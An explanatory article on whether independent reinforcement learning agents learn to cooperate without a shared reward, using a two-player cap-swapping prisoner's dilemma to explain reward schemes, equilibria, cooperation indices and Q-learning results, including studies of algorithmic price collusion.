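# Whether reinforcement learning agents learn to cooperate without a shared reward, and how to test it

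## What does it mean to cooperate without a shared reward?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program acts, receives a numerical score for the result, called a reward, and adjusts its behaviour to earn higher rewards. Multi-agent reinforcement learning applies this method to several programs that act in one environment, such as robots in a warehouse or trading programs in a market. Sometimes a designer wants all the programs to pursue one goal and gives them the same reward. This is often impossible because the programs belong to people with different interests, and each program learns only from its own owner's gains and losses.

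Some researchers report that reinforcement learning agents cooperate even without a shared reward. Whether they do depends on what counts as cooperation and on what information each agent received during training.

The answer matters for firms' pricing software. If rival programs that each learn only from their own firm's profit settle on high prices, customers may pay what a cartel would charge even though nobody agreed to anything. The answer also matters for AI agents with different owners. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) points out that such agents will often have competing goals and no common designer to reconcile them.

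### Agents, rewards and games

An agent is the program that makes the decisions. At each step it observes something about the state of its environment, picks an action and receives a reward, which is a single number. Its policy is the rule that links what it has observed to what it does, usually by giving a probability to each available action. Training changes the policy so as to raise the return, which is the sum of all rewards from now on, with later rewards counting for less:

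G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The discount factor γ (gamma) lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0, only the next reward counts. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third as much as an immediate one, and a reward of 3 per step forever has a discounted total of 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30. We can also read γ as the probability that the interaction continues after each step, so γ = 0.9 describes an interaction that lasts ten rounds on average.

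The usual model for several agents is the stochastic game, also known as a Markov game. It has a set of states, a set of actions for each agent, a rule that gives the probability of the next state, and a separate reward function for each agent. Both the next state and every agent's reward depend on the joint action, which is the combination of all the agents' actions at that step. The simplest case is a repeated game, which has only one state. The agents play the same round, called the stage game, repeatedly.

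The simplest way to train agents in such a game is to let each one learn as though it were alone. An independent learner updates its policy from its own observations and reward, and treats the other agents as part of the environment. But the other agents are learning too, so whenever one agent improves its policy, the environment changes for the rest. *A review of cooperation in multi-agent learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) lists this among the basic difficulties of the field. An action that earned a high reward early in training may earn a low one later because the partner's policy has changed. Standard proofs that a single learner will find its best policy assume an environment with fixed rules, so they do not apply here.

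### The prisoner's dilemma

One small game is enough to define the remaining terms. Bill has a blue cap and would prefer a red one. Rose has a red cap and would prefer a blue one. Each must decide, without knowing the other's choice, whether to keep their cap or give it away. The example comes from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997), and it has the same structure as the better-known story of two suspects in separate cells. Suppose that each values the cap they own at 1 and the other's cap at 3. Giving is then the cooperative action (C) and keeping is defection (D), with these payoffs, Bill's first:

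| | Rose gives (C) | Rose keeps (D) |
|---|---|---|
| **Bill gives (C)** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Bill keeps (D)** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

The four numbers have traditional names. The temptation payoff T = 4 goes to a lone defector, who ends up with both caps. Mutual cooperation pays each player the reward R = 3, mutual defection pays the punishment P = 1, and a lone cooperator gets the sucker's payoff S = 0. Any two-player game in which T > R > P > S for both players is a prisoner's dilemma. (The R here is one particular payoff. It has nothing to do with the reward signal in reinforcement learning.)

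A best response is the choice that earns a player the most, given what the others do. If Rose gives, Bill gets 3 by giving and 4 by keeping. If Rose keeps, he gets 0 by giving and 1 by keeping. Keeping is his best response either way, and the same is true for Rose. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices in which everyone plays a best response, so nobody gains by changing alone. This game has exactly one, in which both keep their caps and get 1 each.

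Both players would be better off if they switched from keeping to giving. The move from (1, 1) to (3, 3) is a Pareto improvement, meaning that at least one player gains and nobody loses. Welfare, the sum of the payoffs, is 6 when both give, 4 when one gives and 2 when both keep. The only equilibrium, in which both keep, therefore has the lowest welfare.

The game originated at the Rand Corporation in early 1950, when Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher wanted to know whether people would learn to reach the equilibrium. They had two colleagues play a game of this type a hundred times in a row, and the colleagues did not defect in every round. John Nash, who commented on a draft of the study, observed that a game repeated without a fixed end has equilibria other than constant defection. This makes it harder to choose a baseline, whether the players are people or learning agents.

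### Three kinds of reward

For a learning agent, payoff and reward can differ. The payoff is what the game gives a player, and the reward is the number that the training procedure feeds to the learning algorithm. A designer can therefore change the reward without changing the game. *Coopetition-Gym v1* (Pant and Yu, 2026) is a collection of twenty test environments built around this distinction, and its three reward settings cover most of what researchers do in practice. In what follows, uᵢ is the payoff of agent i and n is the number of agents.

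- Private reward: rᵢ = uᵢ. Each agent learns from its own payoff only.
- Weighted reward: rᵢ = uᵢ + Σ wᵢⱼuⱼ, summed over all other agents j. Each agent also receives a fraction wᵢⱼ of what the others get.
- Common reward: rᵢ = (u₁ + … + uₙ)/n. Every agent receives the average.

Take the joint action in which Bill gives and Rose keeps, and let the weight be one half. The game has not changed, and yet the two learners receive quite different numbers:

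| Reward | Bill (gives) | Rose (keeps) |
|---|---|---|
| Private | 0 | 4 |
| Weighted, w = ½ | 0 + ½ × 4 = 2 | 4 + ½ × 0 = 4 |
| Common | (0 + 4)/2 = 2 | (0 + 4)/2 = 2 |

Common reward removes the dilemma. Both agents receive 3 if both give, 2 if only one gives and 1 if neither does. If Rose gives, Bill's agent gets 3 for giving and 2 for keeping. If Rose keeps, it gets 2 for giving and 1 for keeping. Giving is now the best response to either choice, so the only Nash equilibrium is the swap, where both give. Using the sum instead of the average doubles every reward but leaves the equilibrium unchanged. An agent that cooperates under these conditions is simply maximising its own reward.

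Common-reward problems can still be hard. Du and colleagues point out that a single team score doesn't show which agent's action earned it, so a useful action and a useless one can receive the same credit. This makes teamwork harder to learn, even though the agents share a goal. An experiment with a common reward can show that agents learn to coordinate towards one goal, but not what they would do if each had its own goal.

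In the cap game, giving is the better choice whatever the partner does, as long as the agent's weight w on the partner's payoff exceeds one third. If the partner gives, giving earns 3 + 3w and keeping earns 4. If the partner keeps, giving earns 4w and keeping earns 1 + w. Pant and Yu model the joint venture in which Samsung and Sony made LCD panels, and set Sony's weight on Samsung's payoff at 0.86 and Samsung's weight on Sony's at 0.64. Agents with those weights would face no dilemma in the cap game, though the one-third threshold does not apply directly to Pant and Yu's environment, which has its own payoffs.

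*Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025) turns this calculation into a general measure. Each agent keeps a share of its own reward and passes the rest to the others, and the game's self-interest level is the largest share that agents can keep while all of them still prefer to cooperate. With n agents, the level ranges from 1/n, where the agents in effect have a common reward, to 1, where no sharing is necessary. The cap game's level is three quarters, so cooperation becomes the selfish choice once each agent gives away slightly more than a quarter of its reward. Agents can sometimes keep more if they may pass different amounts to different partners. In one three-player dilemma in *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (2023), this raises the share that each can keep from three fifths to three quarters.

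Mixing a small share of other agents' payoffs into an agent's reward can therefore determine, before training starts, whether it cooperates. Morri, Abusitta and colleagues (2026) similarly write in *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* that access to other agents' rewards "implicitly introduces additional cooperation into the setting". Their own method is a borderline case. The agent sees only its own reward, but when it chooses an action, it adds the return it would expect in the other player's seat to its own estimated return. Suppose Bill's agent considers giving and predicts that Rose will keep. Its own payoff would be 0 and the payoff in her seat would be 4, so with equal weights the total is 4, which equals the welfare of that outcome. Morri and colleagues describe the sum as a crude approximation of what the two agents earn together. In this method the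 reward is private but the objective is close to a weighted sum of both players' payoffs, so anyone who wants to know what self-interested learning produces has to check both the reward and the objective.

### Outcome, strategy and cause

Even when each agent has its own reward and a clearly selfish objective, "the agents learned to cooperate" can mean several things, and evidence for one meaning may not support another at all.

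Cooperation can mean an outcome in which the agents earn more than they would in the Nash equilibrium of the stage game. This is the easiest meaning to check because it requires only a record of payoffs. It is also weak, because a payoff above the equilibrium doesn't show how the agents reached it. Two agents that choose by tossing a coin will land in each of the four cells equally often and average (3 + 0 + 4 + 1)/4 = 2 per round. That is double the equilibrium payoff, even though neither agent has learned anything.

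Saying that agents cooperate can be a claim about strategy, meaning that each agent responds to the other in a way that makes defection unprofitable. Suppose two pairs of agents play the cap game repeatedly and every agent earns 3 in every round, so the pairs have identical payoff records. In one pair, each agent gives its cap whatever its partner does. In the other, each agent gives in the first round and then copies its partner's previous move. With γ = 0.9, steady cooperation is worth 30. If one agent switches to keeping for good against an unconditional giver, its return is 4/(1 − 0.9) = 40, so cooperation in that pair lasts only until an agent tries keeping. Against a copier, the same switch earns 4 once and 1 in every later round, for a return of 13. An experimenter can tell the pairs apart only by making one agent defect and observing how its partner responds.

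Finally, it can be a causal claim that learning from private reward alone produced the behaviour. Payoffs and strategies cannot establish this by themselves. Two agents that copy each other might have learned to do so from their own payoffs alone, or they might instead have shared a network during training or started from policies that a programmer had already made reciprocal. Telling these cases apart requires knowing how the training worked and what happens when parts of it change.

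The phrase "implicit cooperation" blurs these distinctions. Salazar-Peña, Tabares and González-Mancera (2026), in *MARLEM*, use it for agents that trade electricity in a simulated local market. The agents are decentralised, but the designers add indicators of system-wide performance to each agent's observations and reward. This is a reasonable way to run an energy market, but the indicators are a shared signal, so the cooperation is implicit only in the sense that the agents exchange no messages. Pant and Yu use the phrase in one report both for above-Nash cooperation under private reward and for cooperation that arises because a weighted reward includes the partners' payoffs.

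A stricter sense of "implicit cooperation" is more useful. From here on, the term means only cooperation that agents learn under private reward and that four rival explanations fail to account for.

- A hidden shared signal may have carried information about the others' payoffs or parameters to an agent during training, or tied the agents' updates together.
- The environment may make cooperation the selfish choice, in which case there was no dilemma to overcome.
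- The payoffs may reward something other than cooperation, so that a high score is no sign of it.
- The agents may never have tried a better move, like a pair of unconditional givers who have yet to discover that keeping the cap pays 4.

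## What baseline must the agents beat?

In the cap game, agents that earn more than 1 each per round do better than they would at the stage game's Nash equilibrium. But the repeated game, as Nash observed, has its own equilibria. In one, both agents keep their caps in every round, while in others both give in every round and earn 3 each. Two agents that earn 3 each per round can therefore do much better than the stage game's equilibrium while still playing a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game.

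### The folk theorem

The folk theorem describes which average payoffs the equilibria of a repeated game can produce. It relies on the minmax value, the lowest payoff the other players can hold an agent to when it responds as well as it can. Rose can hold Bill to 1 by keeping her cap, since he then does best by keeping his. She cannot push him lower, so his minmax value is 1, and so is hers.

The players can produce different pairs of average payoffs by mixing the four outcomes of the cap game in different proportions. According to the folk theorem, each such pair that gives both players more than their minmax values results from some equilibrium, provided γ is close enough to 1. Fudenberg and Maskin proved a version of this in 1986 for players who see all past actions and share a random signal. Their equilibria are subgame perfect, which means that each strategy remains a best response after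 any history of play, so no player relies on a threat it would be better off not carrying out. In the proof, the players follow a fixed pattern and punish anyone who departs from it. A patient player loses more from the punishment than it gains by departing.

Some equilibria are very unequal. Suppose Rose always gives, while Bill keeps in two thirds of the rounds and gives in the rest. Bill averages ⅓ × 3 + ⅔ × 4 = 3.67 and Rose averages ⅓ × 3 = 1. If Bill gives slightly more often, Rose averages just above 1, and the arrangement can be an equilibrium if both players are patient enough. Rose goes along with it because refusing would bring a punishment that leaves her slightly worse off.

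*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) concludes that saying "the agents reached an equilibrium" of the repeated prisoner's dilemma "conveys almost nothing". An equilibrium rules out only payoffs below the minmax value and payoffs that no mixture of outcomes could produce, so the useful question is which equilibrium the learning process selected.

Games small enough for a complete count also have many equilibria. *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs* (Eschenbaum and Meylahn, 2026) studies two firms that remember one round and choose among three prices: the stage game's Nash price, the monopoly price that maximises joint profit, and the midpoint. Across all discount factors, this game has 101 equilibria. The main outcome is the Nash price in 28 of them, the midpoint in 48 and the monopoly price in 25. Even in 27 of the 28 Nash-price equilibria,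 a higher price would persist if play started there, because any price cut would trigger a permanent return to the Nash price.

### When cooperation is self-enforcing

How patient the agents must be depends on how they punish. Under grim trigger, an agent cooperates until somebody defects and then defects forever. If both agents play it, each earns R in every round. An agent that defects earns T once and P in every later round, so cooperation is a best response when

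R/(1 − γ) ≥ T + γP/(1 − γ), which simplifies to γ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

For the caps, the threshold is γ = (4 − 3)/(4 − 1) = 1/3. At γ = 0.3, defecting is worth more than cooperating (4.43 versus 4.29), but at γ = 0.4, cooperating is worth more (5 versus 4.67).

Win-stay, lose-shift, also known as Pavlov, has a milder punishment. An agent cooperates if both players chose the same action in the last round, and defects if they chose differently. Suppose Bill and Rose both play Pavlov and Bill defects once. He earns T. Because their actions differed, both defect in the next round and he earns P. Their actions now match, so both go back to cooperating. The defection has changed only two rounds, in which Bill got T + γP instead of R + γR. Cooperating is strictly better when

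γ > (T − R)/(R − P).

In the cap game Bill gains 1 immediately and loses 2 a round later, so γ must be greater than 1/2.

The copying strategy described earlier, usually called tit-for-tat, also punishes for a limited time. An agent that defects once against it and then resumes cooperating gains T − R, but loses R − S in the next round, when it gives alone. For tit-for-tat to sustain cooperation, γ must therefore be at least (T − R)/(R − S) to deter a single defection, and at least the grim-trigger threshold to deter permanent defection.

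Small changes in the payoffs move these thresholds a long way. Many studies use T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, which differ from the cap payoffs only in the temptation:

| Strategy played by both agents | Cap game (4, 3, 1, 0) | Familiar payoffs (5, 3, 1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Grim trigger | γ ≥ 1/3 | γ ≥ 1/2 |
| Tit-for-tat | γ ≥ 1/3 | γ ≥ 2/3 |
| Pavlov | γ > 1/2 | none below 1 |

With the usual payoffs, a player who defects against Pavlov gains 2 now and loses 2 in the next round. The discounted loss is 2γ, which is less than 2 for every γ below 1, so a player always gains by defecting and Pavlov is never an equilibrium. Grim trigger sustains cooperation only when γ is at least 1/2. Garrido-Merchán therefore warns that a researcher who finds defection at γ = 0.4 and cooperation at γ = 0.6 has measured that threshold, and may have learned nothing about the learning algorithm.

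Grim trigger has the lowest threshold because its punishment never ends, but this also makes it fragile. Learning agents explore by taking random actions, and a single accidental defection permanently ends cooperation between two grim-trigger agents, whereas a Pavlov pair recovers after one round of mutual defection.

*Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bertrand, Duque and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that remember one round and play against copies of themselves. Always defecting, grim trigger and Pavlov can each be a stable end point of learning, and each is subgame perfect when γ is high enough. In the cap game at γ = 0.9, the agents may therefore reach an equilibrium that gives each of them 1 or one that gives each of them 3, depending on how they learn.

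### Why memory matters

All three punishing strategies require an agent to know what happened in the last round. An agent that plays the prisoner's dilemma without a record of past actions must give with the same probability in every round, whatever its partner has done. It can't punish defection, so its partner's best response is to keep its cap every time. As Garrido-Merchán notes, policies that ignore history can sustain only the Nash equilibria of the stage game. Raising γ makes no difference, because an agent's patience matters only if its actions now can affect what its partner does later.

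High payoffs among agents without memory need an explanation other than the threat of punishment. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) discusses an earlier study in which Waltman and Kaymak simulated firms that learned how much to produce. The firms produced less than in the stage game's Nash equilibrium, which raised prices, and Waltman and Kaymak called this collusion. But the firms cut output even more when they had no memory and cared only about immediate profit. Such firms cannot punish one another and have no reason to fear punishment, so Calvano and colleagues suspect that they had failed to learn the best strategy.

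This argument applies to a frozen policy, meaning a trained policy tested with learning switched off. While an agent is still learning, its partner's actions affect its rewards, which change its later behaviour even if its policy has no memory. Clifton and Riché, in *Towards Cooperative Learning Equilibrium in Reinforcement Learning*, therefore distinguish the base game, in which the players choose policies, from the learning game, in which the agents' owners choose learning algorithms before play begins. Two policies may form an equilibrium of the base game even though one owner could do better by submitting a different algorithm. A study that claims to have found an equilibrium should specify which game the equilibrium belongs to.

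### The cooperation index and random play

To compare results across games, researchers put payoffs on a common scale. The cooperation index is

(average payoff − stage-game Nash payoff) / (full-cooperation payoff − stage-game Nash payoff).

This measure is 0 at the stage game's Nash equilibrium and 1 at full cooperation. For the caps, it equals (average − 1)/2. Calvano and colleagues apply the same formula to firms' profits, with the monopoly profit as the upper end, and call the result the profit gain.

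Agents that choose by coin toss in the cap game average 2, so their index is (2 − 1)/2 = 0.5. With the familiar payoffs, they average 2.25 and their index is 0.625. Agents often begin training with nearly random behaviour, so they may start above the Nash payoff. An index of 0.5 after training could mean that training had no effect.

Random pricing also earns more than Nash pricing in Eschenbaum and Meylahn's three-price game. Their demand formula implies that it would score about 0.45 on the index. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026), which measures the index over 100 training runs, likewise cautions that a high value may come from chaotic pricing or from prices that stay high whatever the rival does.

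Because the index is an average, it can also hide exploitation. If Rose always gives and Bill always keeps, she earns 0 and he earns 4, so the average is again 2 and the index is 0.5. *Robust Algorithmic Collusion* (2022) therefore reports a separate index for each player alongside the joint one. In this example, Bill's is 1.5 and Rose's is −0.5. In the unequal equilibrium described above, the joint index is about 0.67 even though Rose gains almost nothing.

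A high index also does not establish that the agents are in equilibrium. In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (2026), 1,024 pairs of trained pricing agents had a mean index of 0.668. In 1,023 of those pairs, at least one agent could have earned more by changing its policy while its partner's stayed the same.

Both ends of the scale also need care. Calvano and colleagues let their agents choose from fifteen prices, none equal to the Nash price. Agents that picked the nearest available price above it would score about 0.12 without any collusion, and agents that picked the nearest one below would score about −0.02. At the upper end, full cooperation is a sensible reference only when γ is high enough for an equilibrium to sustain it. The score also depends on whether the index is computed from prices or profits. Eschenbaum and Meylahn's midpoint price is halfway between the Nash and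 monopoly prices, but it scores 0.70 when they compute the index from profits.

### Which reference points to report

No single baseline is enough to interpret an agent's payoff. For the cap game at γ = 0.9, a study should report these:

| Reference point | Average payoff per agent | Cooperation index |
|---|---|---|
| Stage-game Nash equilibrium | 1 | 0 |
| Uniformly random play | 2 | 0.5 |
| Best constant action, repeated by both agents | 3 | 1 |
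| Welfare optimum | 3 | 1 |
| Equilibria of the repeated game | from 1 to 3 | from 0 to 1 |

The best constant action is the single action that earns the most when every agent repeats it in every round. If trained agents do no better than this, their payoffs provide no evidence that they learned to respond to one another.

In the cap game the best constant action is also the welfare optimum, but this is not true of every dilemma. Suppose the temptation payoff were 7. Two agents that always gave would still earn 3 each, while two that took turns giving would average 3.5 each. On a scale where mutual giving counts as full cooperation (1), taking turns would score 1.25. Many studies rule this out by requiring 2R > T + S, which Bertrand and colleagues include when describing a typical repeated prisoner's dilemma.

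The welfare optimum also depends on how one measures welfare. Clifton and Riché use the sum of payoffs in their experiments, but they regard the choice of measure as an ethical judgement for the agents' owners. Another measure multiplies the players' gains over what each would get if they failed to reach a compromise. If each would get 1 in that case, mutual giving scores 2 × 2 = 4, and the unequal equilibrium scores close to 0 because Rose gains so little.

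### Lasting state and fixed endings

The equilibrium of the full game is the hardest reference point to calculate, but it is essential when actions have lasting effects. Suppose two agents fish in a pond, and each takes one or two fish per round. If either takes two, the pond is empty from the next round on. In a single round, taking two is better whatever the other agent does, so an analyst who ignored later rounds would predict that both take two, for a total return of 2 each.

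At γ = 0.9, an agent that takes one fish per round has a return of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 as long as its partner does the same. Taking two would earn 2 and nothing afterwards. Mutual restraint is therefore an equilibrium, even for agents that observe only whether the pond still has fish and remember nothing about each other. Emptying the pond at once is also an equilibrium, since restraint is useless when the partner takes two. An agent that shows restraint is only protecting its own future catch, so comparing its return of 10 with the one-round prediction would overstate how cooperative it is. The same problem arises in a game where cooperation builds trust and trust raises later payoffs.

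Small games of this kind can be solved by hand or by checking every combination of policies, but larger ones are harder. Garrido-Merchán explains that a stochastic game with discounted rewards always has an equilibrium in policies that depend only on the current state, but that the step-by-step calculation that solves single-agent problems does not generally work when agents have different rewards. A best response is much easier to find, because once the partner's policy is fixed, the agent faces an ordinary single-agent problem. Researchers who cannot list a game's equilibria can therefore still check whether two trained agents have reached one, by calculating whether either could gain by changing only its own policy.

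A known last round changes the prediction again. In the final round of the cap game, no punishment can follow, so both agents keep. Because they will keep in that round regardless, a defection in the round before it also goes unpunished. The same reasoning extends back to the first round, so the only prediction is constant defection, however long the game is. This argument, called backward induction, depends on the stage game having a single equilibrium. If it had several, players could punish an early defection by ending on a worse equilibrium.

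Many training environments end each episode after a fixed number of rounds. But the thresholds for grim trigger and Pavlov require that another round always be possible, as when play continues after each round with probability γ. If episodes last exactly 100 rounds and the agents observe the round number, theory predicts defection throughout, even at γ = 0.99. Agents that cannot observe the round number cannot time a defection for the last round, so cooperation may survive. A study with fixed-length episodes should therefore state whether the agents can tell how many rounds remain.

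## Do simple independent learners cooperate in the repeated prisoner's dilemma?

Simple independent learners often do cooperate in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Some learn a strategy that punishes defection. Others have no memory, so they cannot punish defection. They cooperate because they misjudge the value of the two actions, and further play keeps recreating these errors.

Early results gave little sign that simple independent learners cooperate. In 1996, Tuomas Sandholm and Robert Crites trained agents with Q-learning, the method behind most of the later results. The agents learned to play well against a fixed tit-for-tat partner but had much more trouble with a partner that was also learning. Two years later, Caroline Claus and Craig Boutilier distinguished independent learners from agents that keep track of what the others do. Their games gave every agent the same payoff, so the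 agents had to coordinate but faced no dilemma. Both studies are now mainly of historical interest. Barfuss and Meylahn (2023), in *Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation*, suggest that Sandholm and Crites used too few rounds and too little exploration to see much cooperation between learners.

### How Q-learning works

A Q-learning agent keeps a table with one number, Q(s, a), for each state s and action a. The number estimates the return from taking action a in state s and the best-looking actions after that. After each round, the agent updates the entry for the action it has just taken:

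Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward, s′ is the next state, and max Q(s′, a′) is the highest estimate in that state. The sum r + γ max Q(s′, a′) is a new estimate of the return. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the old estimate moves towards the new one. Suppose the old estimate is 7, the reward is 2, the highest estimate in the next state is also 7, and γ = 0.6. The new estimate is 2 + 0.6 × 7 = 6.2. With α = 0.1, the old estimate moves a tenth of the way from 7 to 6.2, which gives 6.92.

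All other entries stay the same, so an agent that stops taking an action also stops correcting its estimate of that action, even if its partner's behaviour changes.

Exploration limits this problem. Under the ε-greedy rule, an agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate, called the greedy action, and occasionally tries something else. Most studies define ε (epsilon) as the probability of choosing at random among all actions, so with two actions the agent takes the lower-rated one with probability ε/2. Bertrand and colleagues, whose proof comes next, define ε as the probability of taking the lower-rated action, so their ε is half as large for the same behaviour.

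The update uses only the agent's own reward and estimates. Other simple learners with private rewards can behave differently. Policy-gradient agents, which adjust their action probabilities directly, typically end up defecting in this game.

### From constant defection to Pavlov

Bertrand and colleagues proved that Q-learning can lead two players out of constant defection. Each player remembers only the previous round, so there are four states: CC, CD, DC and DD, with the player's own action first. Each player's Q-table has eight entries, one for each of the two actions in each state.

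A policy is a fixed point of learning if it is greedy with respect to the estimates it produces. Among symmetric policies, only the three end points described earlier are fixed points. Lose-shift, which cooperates only after both players have defected, is not a fixed point, but the players pass through it on their way to Pavlov.

| Policy | After DD | After CC | After CD or DC |
|---|---|---|---|
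| Always defect | D | D | D |
| Lose-shift | C | D | D |
| Pavlov | C | C | D |
| Grim trigger | D | C | D |

The experiments use a game in which each player has two dollars and may invest them in a pool. The pool grows by a factor g, between 1 and 2, and the players split it equally. Investing is the cooperative action. At g = 1.8, each player gets 3.6 if both invest and 2 if neither does. If only one invests, the investor gets 1.8 and the other player gets 3.8. The discount factor, γ = 0.6, is far above the threshold for Pavlov in this game, which is 0.125.

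The simplest version of the proof has no exploration and starts with both players defecting. While they defect, only Q(DD, D) changes. It moves towards 2/(1 − 0.6) = 5, the value of permanent mutual defection. Q(DD, C) stays at its starting value because nobody cooperates. If that value is above 5, Q(DD, D) eventually falls below it, and both players switch to the lose-shift policy, in which they cooperate after mutual defection.

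This first switch depends on overestimating the value of cooperating. Against a partner that always defects, cooperating once is worth only 1.8 + 0.6 × 5 = 4.8. Starting values above the true ones are called optimistic.

Under lose-shift, the players alternate between CC and DD, because they defect after CC and cooperate after DD. Learning now moves Q(DD, C) towards 7.5 and Q(CC, D) towards 6.5. If Q(CC, C) started above 6.5, Q(CC, D) eventually falls below it, and the players switch to Pavlov, cooperating after both CC and DD.

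From then on, both players cooperate in every round, and Q(CC, C) moves towards 3.6/(1 − 0.6) = 9. Cooperation becomes more secure if Q(CC, C) started below 9 and so rises, but if it started above 9, it falls, possibly below Q(CC, D), and the players may start defecting again. The formal conditions also require Q(DD, C) to start below 6.5 and Q(DD, D) to start below Q(CC, C). The proof uses the second requirement to show that the players do not return from lose-shift to constant defection.

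Suppose the table starts with Q(DD, C) = 6, Q(DD, D) = 7, Q(CC, C) = 8 and Q(CC, D) = 8.5. At the learning rate of 0.1 that Bertrand and colleagues used, the players defect for 17 rounds, alternate between cooperating and defecting for four, and then cooperate in every round. If Q(DD, C) started at 4.9 instead, they would never stop defecting. If Q(CC, C) started at 6 instead, they would alternate forever, with an average payoff of 2.8 and a cooperation index of 0.5. In the runs that Bertrand and colleagues plotted, breaking any of the main conditions kept the players from reaching Pavlov.

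Exploration makes the path less certain because a player that tries cooperating while its partner defects earns 1.8, which lowers the estimate that the first switch depends on. Bertrand and colleagues prove that the players still reach a cooperative policy with high probability if the learning and exploration rates are low enough. However, the theorem counts both Pavlov and lose-shift as cooperative, and lose-shift players cooperate only in every other round. In simulations with 100 runs of 2,000 rounds for each combination of the two rates, low rates produced the most cooperation, and an exploration rate of 0.2 produced none.

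Programmers can set a table's starting values directly, but they can't easily do this in deep Q-learning, which replaces the table with a neural network. Bertrand and colleagues therefore trained a small network against a random partner for 500 iterations. The network then played against itself while its exploration rate fell from 0.5 to 0.01. Across several random seeds, it went from always defecting to playing Pavlov. It took a different route from the table, learning to cooperate first after CD, then after DD, and finally after CC. At around iteration 6,000 it began to defect again after CD, which left it playing Pavlov.

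The practice against a random partner probably matters a great deal. A random partner cooperates half the time, so both actions look better than they would against a defector. In the table version with g = 1.8 and γ = 0.6, random play leads to estimates of 7.25 for defecting and 7.05 for cooperating in every state. The agent prefers to defect, but its estimate for cooperation is far above 5. These estimates violate two of the formal conditions, but the conditions are sufficient, not necessary, and players who start from these estimates still reach Pavlov after nine rounds without exploration.

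### One table or two

The main limit of this proof is that both players use the same table, which is updated each round from one player's experience. The rewards are private, but the table is a shared signal that links the players' behaviour. Both players change policy in the same round, so without exploration, neither ever cooperates while the other defects.

With separate tables, Bill might start cooperating while Rose's table still gives defection the higher value. He would then earn 1.8 in the round where the proof requires him to earn 3.6. The tables would stay identical if they started with the same values and the agents never explored, but exploration or a small difference at the start can make them differ. Bertrand and colleagues call the shared table the major limitation of their analysis.

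Agents with separate tables can still learn to cooperate. Barfuss and Meylahn gave each agent its own table, its own reward and random starting values. The agents learned with Expected SARSA, a close relative of Q-learning that replaces the highest estimate in the next state with an average weighted by how often the agent would take each action. The payoffs were T = 1.5, R = 1, P = 0 and S = −0.2, with γ = 0.98, α = 0.1 and ε = 0.01. Over 1,000 runs, the agents ended up cooperating almost all the time, after about a million rounds.

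To find out why, Barfuss and Meylahn studied idealised agents that know their partner's current policy exactly. If these agents always switch straight to a best response, at most 1.6% of starting points lead to Pavlov. If they move their estimates only part of the way at each update, the share rises to 40–50%, as long as the learning and exploration rates are below about 0.1.

Barfuss and Meylahn then reintroduced randomness. Each agent kept its policy fixed for a batch of a few thousand rounds, then updated its estimates from that batch. In over 80% of the 1,000 runs, the agents learned Pavlov, and they needed only about 100,000 rounds. Barfuss and Meylahn classified runs by strategy, so random play could not inflate the count.

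Random variation in an agent's experience therefore roughly doubled the rate of cooperation. The share of runs in always defect or grim trigger rose and then fell, while the share in Pavlov kept growing. Barfuss and Meylahn suggest that a streak of unusual results dislodges agents from the other two policies more easily than from Pavlov, but they had no formal theory of this effect.

Meylahn and Schäfer (2026), in *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners*, turned the idea into a prediction for ordinary Q-learning with two tables. Their agents never stop exploring, so they keep moving among 256 possible pairs of policies, and the question is how much time they spend in cooperative ones. Meylahn and Schäfer found that cooperative policies can dominate even when exploration continues at a constant rate. Earlier critics had argued that cooperation in simulations might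 be an artefact of exploration that fades during training.

Their prediction rests on the gap between an agent's estimates of its two actions. A wide gap is hard for a few unusual results to reverse, so the agents should spend more time in the equilibrium with the wider gap. Across extensive simulations, this rule distinguished settings where cooperation dominates from the rest with macro F1 scores of 0.85 to 0.95. (Macro F1 is a measure of classification accuracy with a maximum of 1.)

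A rough version of the comparison ignores exploration. Under always defect, the gap is P − S, the payoff lost by cooperating alone for one round. Under Pavlov, it is γ(R − P) − (T − R), the loss from being punished minus the immediate gain from defecting. In the investment game with g = 1.8 and γ = 0.6, the gaps are 0.2 for always defect and 0.76 for Pavlov, so Pavlov should be much more stable. In the cap game at γ = 0.9, they are 1 and 0.8, which slightly favours defection. Pavlov is an equilibrium in both games, but results from the investment game may overstate how easily Q-learners cooperate in other prisoner's dilemmas.

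### Cooperation without memory

An agent with no memory has only two entries in its table, Q(C) and Q(D). Since such agents cannot punish defection, they should learn to defect.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, Banchio and Mantegazza (2022) simulated pairs of memoryless Q-learners in the investment game and found that they learned to defect only when the game's parameter g was low. When g was high, the agents cooperated most of the time, with irregular spells of defection. A run counted as defection if both agents defected in more than half the rounds. The simulations used ε = 0.1, α = 0.05 and γ = 0.9, and both agents started with estimates higher than any return they could achieve. The main text gives 100 runs for each value of g, while the caption of the results chart gives 1,000.

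At g = 1.8, each agent earns 3.6 while both cooperate. Now and then one of them tries defecting and earns 3.8, so its Q(D) slowly rises above its Q(C) and it starts to defect regularly. Its partner now earns only 1.8 from cooperating and soon defects too. Both agents then earn 2, and Q(D) falls quickly because they update it in almost every round. They rarely update Q(C), so it stays close to the value it had when both were cooperating. Q(D) soon drops below Q(C), both agents return to cooperation, and the cycle repeats.

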